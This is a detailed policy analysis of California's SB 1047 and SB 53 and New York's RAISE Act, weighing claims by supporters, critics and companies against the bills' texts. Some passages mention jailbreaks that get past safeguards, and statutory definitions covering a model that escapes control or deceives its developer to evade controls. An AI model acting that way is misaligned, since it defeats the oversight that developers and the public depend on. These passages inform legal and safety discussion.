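Brookings used the definition to answer later critics, including researchers at Caltech whose letter called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible". It fairly noted that the bill already disclaimed full certainty when they wrote. Brookings was less fair when it listed "certify" among critics' misleading words, because developers did have to certify that they had complied. The critics' mistake was to say that developers had to certify the safety of every possible use.

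Jessica Taylor, a critic who read the bill very strictly, made a better objection. She did not think any developer could honestly give assurance that its safety protocol would work, because users can usually "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and no company knew how to prevent this. The disclaimer about full certainty does not help much, because if experts can get past every known safeguard, a developer may lack even moderate confidence in them.

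Mowshowitz conceded that giving reasonable assurance "seems hard". He proposed that developers stop relying on safeguards and instead test what experts can do with a version of the model that has none. If even that version cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe, the developer can honestly say so. He thought he could already give such assurance for every public model of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

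This works only while models are too weak to be dangerous. Once a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, the developer would have to rely on the safeguards, and Taylor's objection would apply again. Mowshowitz accepted this and wrote that assurance might become impractical for highly capable models, in which case developers should change their plans, perhaps by restricting access or not releasing the model. Taylor concluded that the state would do better to drop the bill or openly ban the training of covered models. They largely agreed about the technical problem, but he thought a rule that stopped some releases was working as intended, while she thought it was in effect a ban.

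He also expected courts to be more forgiving than she did, and told readers that a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions was "a complete defense". The bill did not go that far, because the good-faith clause among the developer's duties covered only mistakes about the limited duty exemption. The other duties required the developer's measures to be reasonable, so a well-meaning but careless developer could still violate them.

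The 20 June amendment helped developers more than one might infer from the argument over "assurance". Before then, a developer seeking the exemption had to be confident that its model lacked a dangerous ability. Afterwards, the developer's protocol only had to give assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, so safeguards and a low likelihood of misuse could count in the developer's favor.

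In August, reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance. Reasonable care is the usual test for negligence, and courts have applied it for centuries. Brookings thought that it probably demanded less of developers but made the law more predictable. The final text also told courts what to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol and whether the developer followed it
- how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models
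- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

None of these would decide a case alone. The comparison with other companies gave developers some protection, though it would have been less useful to the public if the whole industry was careless.

After the change, Mowshowitz wrote in his August guide that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything." That was true of the standard of care, but the bill also kept its separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which applied however careful the developer had been. A company that had done everything it could to make a model safe, and still found the remaining risk unreasonable, would not have been allowed to release it.

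A group of Democrats in Congress raised a related objection, that developers would have to follow testing guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before it existed. *Setting the Record Straight*, from the campaign for the bill, replied that the bill did not require this, and that NIST had in any case published guidance in July. The reply was right about the final text. Until 20 June, however, the bill made NIST's guidance binding on developers without an exemption, as it did the Frontier Model Division's, so the objection would have been sound two months earlier.

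### When the attorney general could sue

Wiener's letter was less reliable about when the state could sue. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had warned of new liability. Wiener replied that existing law already let people sue the developer of any AI model, large or small, that harmed them, and that SB 1047 was much narrower. He wrote that it allowed only the attorney general to sue, and "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

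This misdescribed his own bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the text as of 1 July, the attorney general could sue anyone reasonably suspected of a violation. Court orders and damages were available only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", but either could exist without a catastrophe. The analysis also listed fines, which it did not tie to harm, of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

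The bill changed again on 3 July, but the change did not make Wiener right. Andreessen Horowitz cited the July text when it described the same percentages and possible orders to shut down or delete a model, and it did not mention a catastrophe. As an opponent, it might have left out a helpful condition, but Brookings, which defended the bill, also said that the state could sue over "negligent pre-harm safety practices" until the August amendments. The word "only" was also soon out of date. Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* reproduces a summer version of the bill's official summary, probably of the July text, in which the Labor Commissioner could sue as well as the attorney general.

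Wiener's phrase "if and only if" excludes the fines and court orders, and he used it in a letter meant to correct other people's inaccuracies. He may have been thinking of damages, which are paid only when somebody has suffered harm. Mowshowitz had correctly written in May that the attorney general could sue a developer who violated the statute, without saying that a catastrophe had to come first.

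Andreessen Horowitz also disputed Wiener's claim that existing law exposed developers to more liability, arguing that contracts between developers and their users often prevent negligence claims over purely financial losses. This is a reasonable point about a business whose software fails, but it has little to do with catastrophes. Most victims of a cyberattack on a hospital would have no contract with the developer, and their injuries would not be purely financial.

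The firm was right that SB 1047 created new duties and new penalties for breaking them. It exaggerated when it warned that startups could lose access to a model "if the AG orders the developer to shut down" the model. The attorney general could only ask a court for such an order. A law firm's summary of the bill on Mondaq likewise said "the court may award" these orders.

Outside its passages on shutdown and relocation, Wiener's letter was mixed. Y Combinator had claimed that the "frontier model" label might apply to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term, even though it would have created a Frontier Model Division. His main answer was sound, because the bill's computing and cost thresholds excluded ordinary software. He also said that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, although he had said earlier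 in the letter that it also covered heavy fine-tuning.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* repeated Wiener's description of the jail claim as "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". It did not explain what perjury requires or mention that developers did have to sign under penalty of perjury. Wiener was right on this point, but readers had to take his word for it, and taking his word on the attorney general's powers would have misled them.

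### Fines and court orders in the final text

After the August amendments, the final text let the attorney general fine a developer only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just passed the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

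Brookings called this the most significant amendment to the bill and said Anthropic had requested it. But Brookings was too narrow in saying that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Under the final text, the attorney general could also seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning a court order to do or stop doing something, or a ruling that the developer was breaking the law, and neither depended on harm.

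Mowshowitz correctly told readers in his guide that if a developer failed to take reasonable care and no harm followed, the state could seek only a court order. However, he and Brookings both overstated the harm needed for a fine. They wrote of "critical harm", but the clause on fines required only that a violation cause bodily harm or damage to property. Read literally, the clause could have applied to a developer whose missing safeguards led to a single injury.

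The harm requirement also did not apply to every fine. Companies that rented out large computing clusters could be fined up to $50,000 for failing to check a customer, even if no harm resulted, and more for repeated violations. Auditors faced similar fines for misconduct, and the state could fine developers for retaliating against whistleblowers.

If a company had trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol, and the attorney general had found out before anything went wrong, the state could have sought a fine immediately under the June text. Under the final text, which included Anthropic's change, the state could have asked a court to order the company to write the protocol, but could not have fined it unless the omission already posed an imminent danger. Brookings thought the change significantly weakened the bill's protection.

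Mowshowitz counted it among the compromises but put more weight on publicity. Outsiders could read the published safety protocols and audit reports, spot a bad plan and press the company or the attorney general to act. Companies could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public, and those redactions might remove the details an outside expert would most need. The attorney general could demand the full versions, so the state's ability to act before a disaster would have depended largely on whether that office had staff who could understand them.

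## Defending California's SB 53 in 2025

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without rejecting the idea of regulating frontier AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". It also recounts that he then convened a group of experts to work out a framework. The group's June 2025 report recommended above all that AI companies be more open about how they manage risk, and Wiener built SB 53 around that idea.

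### What the law requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the law as Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

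| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from the company's own use of a model | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
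| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nor about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish employees who handle safety risks | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
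| Maximum fine | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The "single incident" requirement rules out adding up the harm from thousands of unconnected scams, which Quintin Pope had worried SB 1047 might allow.

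The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for not following the framework it has published.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of incident it covers require actual harm. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state unless the theft led to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

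SB 53 left out most of what people had fought over in 2024. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, forbid the release of a dangerous model, or set a standard of care. It also creates no new regulator. Incident reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can seek a fine.

SB 53 also dropped the rules on derivative models. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and lightly fine-tunes it has no duties. The definition of a frontier model makes this slightly less clear, because it adds the computing power used in the original training to that used in later modifications without specifying who did the original training.

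### Small companies

*SB 53 FAQs* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers common objections and cites the clause for each answer. It was the closest equivalent to Mowshowitz's guides to SB 1047. Its writer also produced an annotated copy of the bill. The FAQ describes the summer version of the bill, which legislators changed in several places before the final vote.

The FAQ said the bill would impose no new regulations on early-stage companies, because its safety and transparency duties applied only to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations. That was a fair description of the bill's text at the time. The FAQ also cited an estimate that a training run of that size would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024, more than most young companies could pay.

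Legislators then raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, but they also gave frontier developers below it a few duties. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* (2025), a news report, noted the change and credited Politico with the story. A company with $300 million in revenue and a frontier model no longer had to publish a safety framework, while a company with the same amount of computing but hardly any revenue now had to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model. The claim that the bill put "no new regulations" on startups was therefore no longer quite right by the time it passed.

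The burden on such a company is small. It does not have to publish any safety tests, and the act's penalty clause does not apply to it. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so the lighter duties will apply to more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, still opposed the bill and urged Newsom to veto it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz was less hostile than in 2024, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged "some thoughtful provisions" for startups.

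Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) reported the other complaints, which were needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The bill largely addresses the second complaint by letting companies redact trade secrets. But the FAQ went too far in describing redactions as "entirely up to the developer's discretion". The enacted law allows only redactions that are "necessary" for listed purposes, and the company must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

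The FAQ called the worry about a patchwork of state laws legitimate. It replied that small developers were exempt and that bills in New York and Michigan contained the same main requirements, so a company complying with those would have little more to do in California. This shows that a third law might add little work, but not that the laws would match. The FAQ itself said that the three bills used three different tests to decide who was covered.

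Andreessen Horowitz also argued that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, risked breaching constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. Narrowing SB 53 did not remove that objection, because its definitions of a developer, like SB 1047's, do not specify where the developer is or where its customers live.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), made the most prominent attack on SB 53 without mentioning the bill. On 11 August 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked Newsom to avoid duplicating rules that existed elsewhere. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

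Mowshowitz replied in early September in *OpenAI #14* (2025), calling the letter "deeply bad faith". His best point was that signing a code is different from complying with it. Under Lehane's wording, companies had only to sign or enter agreements, so a company could have signed the European code, ignored it and still satisfied California.

Mowshowitz said that anyone who read the European code and SB 53 would see that one could not replace the other, but he did not compare them himself. Transformer explained that the code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model and its tests) but not to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made much the same point in posts that Mowshowitz reproduced. SB 53 was therefore stricter about what companies had to make public, but the FAQ adds, in Lehane's favor, that the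 code demands more detail in a company's framework than SB 53 does.

Lehane also argued that a state "simply cannot do" safety testing that requires national security expertise. Mowshowitz said it was false that California lacked the capacity, but he did not need to dispute this because SB 53 did not require the state to test anything.

In his answer about small developers, he wrongly wrote that a company now had to spend "a full $500 million in training compute" to be covered. The $500 million was annual revenue, and a qualifying training run could cost far less. He also judged the letter partly by amendments made after Lehane wrote it. In mid-August the bill still required outside audits from 2030, and the revenue threshold was still $100 million. Lehane's concern about small developers was weak even so, since the text of 11 August already exempted companies below that threshold.

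Brundage and Mowshowitz both read threats into the letter, and Brundage mentioned vague hints that OpenAI might withdraw products or leave California. The letter does not go that far. It warns that a liability regime could push smaller developers out of the state and that California could fall behind, but does not mention OpenAI leaving. The reference to liability was misplaced because SB 53 fines companies for breaking its transparency rules and does not make them pay for harm their models cause.

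*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a longer rebuttal, argued that resisting light rules now would lead to harsher ones after a disaster. The prediction is reasonable, but the post misquotes the letter. It quotes Lehane as writing that the code requires signatories to uphold "principles of transparency, safety, and fairness", but no such sentence appears in the letter OpenAI published.

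The enacted law contains a limited version of what Lehane wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, even if they don't require it to report to California. The option covers only incident reporting, and the European code cannot qualify. A developer that chooses this option violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, which deals with Mowshowitz's objection about empty signatures.

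After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI may have been referring to this clause, but that does not show that its letter led to the clause.

### Fewer clauses to argue about

In *OpenAI #14*, Mowshowitz wrote mostly about OpenAI's conduct, including its part in a new $100 million political fund to oppose state regulation. Unlike in his guides to SB 1047, he quoted none of SB 53's clauses. His follow-up, *OpenAI #15* (2025), was about the company's legal demands to people who had campaigned for SB 53, including Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 and now worked for the advocacy group Encode.

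The opponents' tactics probably explain part of this change. Transformer reported that they were now making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public essays, which left fewer claims for a newsletter to correct. There was also less in the bill to misread. SB 53 did not require a shutdown switch, so critics could hardly say that such a requirement banned open models.

The FAQ answered that fear anyway. The summer text required a large developer's safety policy to state whether the company could promptly shut down copies of its models under its control. The FAQ correctly said that a company did not have to maintain this ability. The final text dropped even the disclosure requirement.

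Its answer on liability was also correct but incomplete. A company that follows the transparency rules cannot be sued under SB 53 if its model causes a catastrophe. But Transformer pointed out that victims suing under existing law could use the published safety policies to show what a careful company would have done. The bill could therefore make such cases easier to win without creating a new right to sue over harm.

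### Former critics

Dean Ball had been SB 1047's most careful opponent in the newsletters. He worked for the federal government until mid-August 2025, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation and returned to writing. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* (2025) quoted his August post, in which he credited SB 53's drafters with having "shown respect for technical reality" and some restraint. He told TechCrunch, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (2025), that the bill was a "victory for reasonable voices".

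After the signing, he called SB 53 "really-not-very-harmful-and-actually-in-many-ways-good" in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025). In early September he had given roughly 75 percent odds that the bill would become law by the end of the month, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

This view was consistent with Ball's earlier arguments. He had objected to SB 1047's duty of care for models that other people modify, its uncertain effect on open releases and its new state office, and SB 53 has none of these. He did tell Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make most Americans trust AI companies more, but he added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

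Ball was more critical of opponents who had spent the year on SB 53. He thought it was arguably among the mildest of the eight AI bills Newsom signed that session. AB 325, a law on pricing algorithms, worried him much more because he thought it could apply to a business owner who types competitors' prices into a spreadsheet. He said it carries up to three years in prison, and wrote that libertarians in technology had hardly discussed it because they were busy fighting the AI safety community.

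Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was a member of Newsom's expert group. As the FAQ explained, the group's report set out principles and did not advocate specific policies, and Transformer noted that it contained no serious discussion of liability. Transformer's claim that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored" the bill Newsom had vetoed therefore exaggerates how far Li and her colleagues had moved.

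Meta, which had not campaigned for SB 53, called the new law "a positive step." Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, though it said it would prefer federal rules. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Because Anthropic would have to follow the law, its support is evidence that a large developer considered the burden acceptable, but little evidence of whether the law is strong enough.

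### What the defenders conceded

Transformer acknowledged that, with audits removed, enforcement was now "more 'trust' than 'verify'", and that catching a company breaking its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. It also thought the bill was probably too weak to protect against existential risk.

Transformer and the FAQ both said that the bill's whistleblower protections would cover contractors and other outside collaborators. The enacted chapter excludes them and protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

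The fines also shrank. The FAQ listed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that caused catastrophic risk. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a company that broke several rules could owe more. Even so, these fines hardly seem like the "severe consequences" in Newsom's veto message.

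In one respect, SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed. Under SB 1047's final text, the state generally had to wait for harm or imminent danger before fining a developer. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine as soon as a large developer fails to publish or follow its framework.

The thresholds could also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The summer version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, starting in 2027, and legislators decide whether to make them.

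Companies also define much of what they have to do. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), a supporter's summary written after the signing, puts "approaches" in quotation marks because the law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject but does not say what a good approach would be. The summary calls the law "a pretty great step" but expresses hope that future legislation will build on it.

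In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* turned this into a criticism, noting that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, require any particular test or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the tests the company chose. The law's text supports these points, but if a company's framework says it will not release a model that fails, releasing one would break the law.

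But a company can weaken that promise. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The report it publishes with the model must summarize the risk assessments and their results, which would give some warning.

SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases without naming any tests, and developers would have written their own testing plans. Stanford Law School was therefore wrong to say, in comparing SB 53 with SB 1047, that the earlier bill banned the release of models that failed "defined safety tests". Anthropic's phrase about technical mandates gives a similar impression, although SB 1047 would have required audits and a shutdown capability.

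### The law in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes the new duties on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page and quotes the requirement to submit summaries of risks from internal use.

Lehane feared that badly designed rules would make California lose its lead in AI, while the FAQ expected minimal extra compliance costs for companies that already followed similar laws. The official record will do little to test either prediction before 2027. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal risk are all exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce anonymized reports each year, starting from 1 January 2027. No clause requires companies to disclose their compliance costs.

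Outsiders can read the published frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They can check whether a framework covers the ten subjects the law requires, and compare the company's conduct with its framework. If they find a discrepancy, they can accuse the company publicly or tell the attorney general, but only a court can establish a violation and impose a fine.

A published framework is also weak evidence that the law changed anything. Transformer noted that most of the companies SB 53 targeted already published safety policies and model cards, though inconsistently. A better test would be whether they now publish on time for every release, and whether they keep their promises when breaking them would be profitable.

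## Reading and defending New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through California's. Like SB 1047 but unlike the final SB 53, the bill assigned duties to developers based on how much they had spent on computing and barred them from releasing dangerous models. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2025), a guide whose title is a rude abbreviation of "read the bill", came out soon after the vote. The figures he reported add up to 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate.

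### Who had to do what

As passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

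Only a "large developer" had duties, meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. Anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties.

Mowshowitz told readers that the bill would affect a handful of large companies. By his count, xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. He also cited a forecast by o3-pro, an OpenAI model, that by 2029 about six American companies would train frontier models and about six others would make distillations costing over $5 million. The forecast makes the bill look broader than it was. A company that had spent $6 million on a distillation would still have been far below the $100 million total, so most of the companies making distillations would probably have had no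 duties.

One reader pointed out that the rules covered a model only if it met both the computing and cost thresholds, so a model trained with 10^26 operations for $99 million would be exempt, and that cheaper hardware would make this easier. The SB 53 FAQ estimates that a run of that size cost about $70 million in mid-2024, which suggests that such models could already have been exempt.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy and let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the rest on request. It also had to keep its test records for five years after the model went out of use, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Mowshowitz correctly said that the bill left the choice of safeguards to the company. But he overstated this freedom when he joked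 that Meta could publish a plan saying it ran no tests. The bill required every protocol to describe a testing procedure in detail.

He also told readers that "deploying" meant giving outsiders access, but the bill's definition included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. A developer would have needed a protocol before using an unreleased model in its own business.

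The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. In his summary, Mowshowitz treated autonomy and crime as alternatives, but the bill required both when no such weapon was involved. A cyberattack that people directed would not have counted, however much damage it did. He quoted the clause just above his summary, so careful readers could catch the mistake.

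Other supporters made the threshold sound higher than it was. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* mentioned 100 deaths but left out serious injuries.

Only the attorney general could sue, seeking either a court order or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mowshowitz noted that the state could act before anyone was hurt. This differed from SB 1047's final text, which generally tied fines to harm or imminent danger.

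### The 72-hour report

A large developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Any known critical harm counted as an incident. Four other kinds of event counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, the failure of important controls, and unauthorized use.

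Some critics said the deadline would distract a company from dealing with the emergency. Mowshowitz answered with a two-sentence sample report, in which a company says that someone gained unauthorized access to its model and that it is now more worried about unauthorized access. The sample would probably not have been enough, because a report had to explain why the event qualified by connecting it to a possible catastrophe.

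Still, he was right that such a report takes little time to write. Working out whether an event qualifies could take much longer, and he did not discuss this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported. "Unauthorized use" could be one of them, since people constantly break the terms of popular chatbots and a company would have to decide which cases mattered.

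### A transparency bill with a ban in it

Mowshowitz called RAISE "centrally a transparency bill", mainly because of the changes he expected from it. He wrote that most of the companies affected already published safety plans and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. Outsiders could then criticize the plans and press for better ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* used almost the same label in October.

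Two of the duties went beyond disclosure. A large developer had to implement appropriate safeguards, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have published an excellent plan and all its test results and still broken the law by releasing the model. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop the release, which would worry a large company far more than a $10 million fine.

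Mowshowitz gave this ban its own heading but only two sentences, saying that nobody should release such a model anyway. SB 1047 had nearly the same rule, and its effect on open models was the hardest question he and Ball argued about in 2024. His label was a reasonable forecast of the bill's everyday effect, but it left out the bill's strongest power.

The RAISE Act raised the same question but gave developers one useful protection. A developer was responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Developers can easily foresee that someone will misuse an open model, but a catastrophe might not be a probable consequence. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers two days before the bill passed, still warned that it would undermine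 New York's position as a center of AI innovation.

Two defenders described the ban too narrowly. Transformer wrote that it applied if a company's own tests found an unreasonable risk, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that it applied if evaluations showed one. The clause did not mention tests, so a company that tested badly or ignored an outside warning could also have violated it.

### Readers with the wrong print

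In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader asked where he had found the $5 million floor for distilled models, which was not in the text the reader had found on the State Senate's website. Another reader explained that the current version was A6453B and that the site's download link led to an older one.

The first reader thought the floor was very important and gave the example of a hedge fund that spends $100 million training specialized models, at least one of which costs $5 million. An intern there spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that the reader assumed was over the computing threshold. The reader feared that, without the floor, the intern's model would bring the whole fund under the law.

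But the older text did not cover the fund either. The New York State Senate's matching A print set no minimum cost in its definition of a frontier model, but it put the same $5 million threshold in its definition of a large developer. A company had to have trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million and to have spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The intern's model cost far less than $5 million, and the fund's specialized models did not count toward the $100 million because nothing in the example made them frontier models.

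Moving the floor mattered more to large AI companies. Suppose a lab spends $150 million on a frontier model and then $1 million distilling it into a smaller one. Under the A print, the smaller model was also a frontier model, so the lab needed a protocol for it and could not release it if it was too dangerous. The B print exempted the smaller model from the ban, although by definition it had similar abilities.

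Another reader quoted a rule from the older print that required some companies to write a safety protocol before training. The B print had dropped that rule, along with yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections.

Professional writers made the same kind of error about auditors, which the bill that passed did not require. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported after the vote that a qualified third party would have to review the safety plans. The law professor Peter Salib, defending the bill that month, repeated a critic's worry that there might be too few auditors to do what "the law requires".

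### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz had tried to stop the bill before it passed. Mowshowitz reported that the firm had circulated a memo and was said to be calling legislators. He did not quote the memo or answer its arguments, so readers could not judge from his guide whether the firm had misread anything.

When Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", Mowshowitz replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. He did not show that none had spent $100 million on frontier models, but he was probably close to right, since he knew of only one model above the computing threshold. "Eviction" was also the wrong word, because the bill applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a company could not escape it by moving to New Jersey and keeping its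 New York customers.

The Chamber also claimed legislators had rushed the bill. Transformer disagreed, noting that it had first covered the bill in January. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored it, later said he had sent leading AI companies a draft in 2024. But a reader of Mowshowitz's guide dated the bill's last two versions to 3 and 9 June, so the final text was three days old when it passed. The Chamber therefore had a small point about timing, but the last changes mostly removed duties from its own side.

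In October, Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and spent over $100,000 on online ads against RAISE and other state bills. Its Google ads about RAISE had appeared more than six million times. In ads on X, the network warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". Supporters pointed to a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed RAISE, though Mowshowitz admitted that few of them thought the issue important.

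The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, predicted "unworkable burdens on technology developers". The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025) objected that the bill regulated only the developers of frontier models. That was accurate, but adding duties for companies that use those models would have covered many of the startups that the Chamber wanted to protect.

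Clark's other concern, about "a real risk to smaller companies", had some support in the bill's history. The New York State Assembly's original March text set the maximum fine at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations. By June, legislators had replaced the percentages with fixed amounts, which favored the biggest developers. The maximum first fine rose from $5 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $100 million, and fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion. Even the smaller company in this example is very large by most standards, though, and a court could have set a lower fine for a less severe violation.

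### State or federal rules

Kevin Frazier argued against RAISE in Lawfare. Salib (2025) replied there with *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, which the Institute for Law and AI reposted. He also responded to Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, who had together called in 2024 for Congress to override state AI laws. According to Salib, all three took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and wanted targeted rules against it, but they wanted the federal government to make those rules.

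Ball and Rozenshtein worried about conflicting state laws, and about one state's attitude to risk, which "may not be representative of the country as a whole". These worries were a stronger argument against the ban than against the duty to publish a plan. A company can publish one more document for New York without changing what it offers elsewhere, but it cannot release a model's weights to everyone except New Yorkers. A New York court that found a release too risky could therefore have blocked it for the whole country.

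Salib replied that no state yet had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not create a patchwork. Other states might copy it, and Congress could still step in if they passed bad laws. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws that was unlikely to come with federal safety rules. He thought critics were comparing RAISE with an ideal federal law that nobody was offering.

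Salib's answer about patchworks was right in June but stopped applying in September, when Newsom signed SB 53. By then Congress had dropped the ban on state laws from the budget bill. Salib expected states to copy each other, and they did, though New York copied California rather than the reverse. His strongest point was that anyone who rejects a state law in favor of a federal one should explain why the federal law is likely to pass. Frazier's side could reply that waiting does little harm if the state law would not help much, so the choice also depends on how useful RAISE was.

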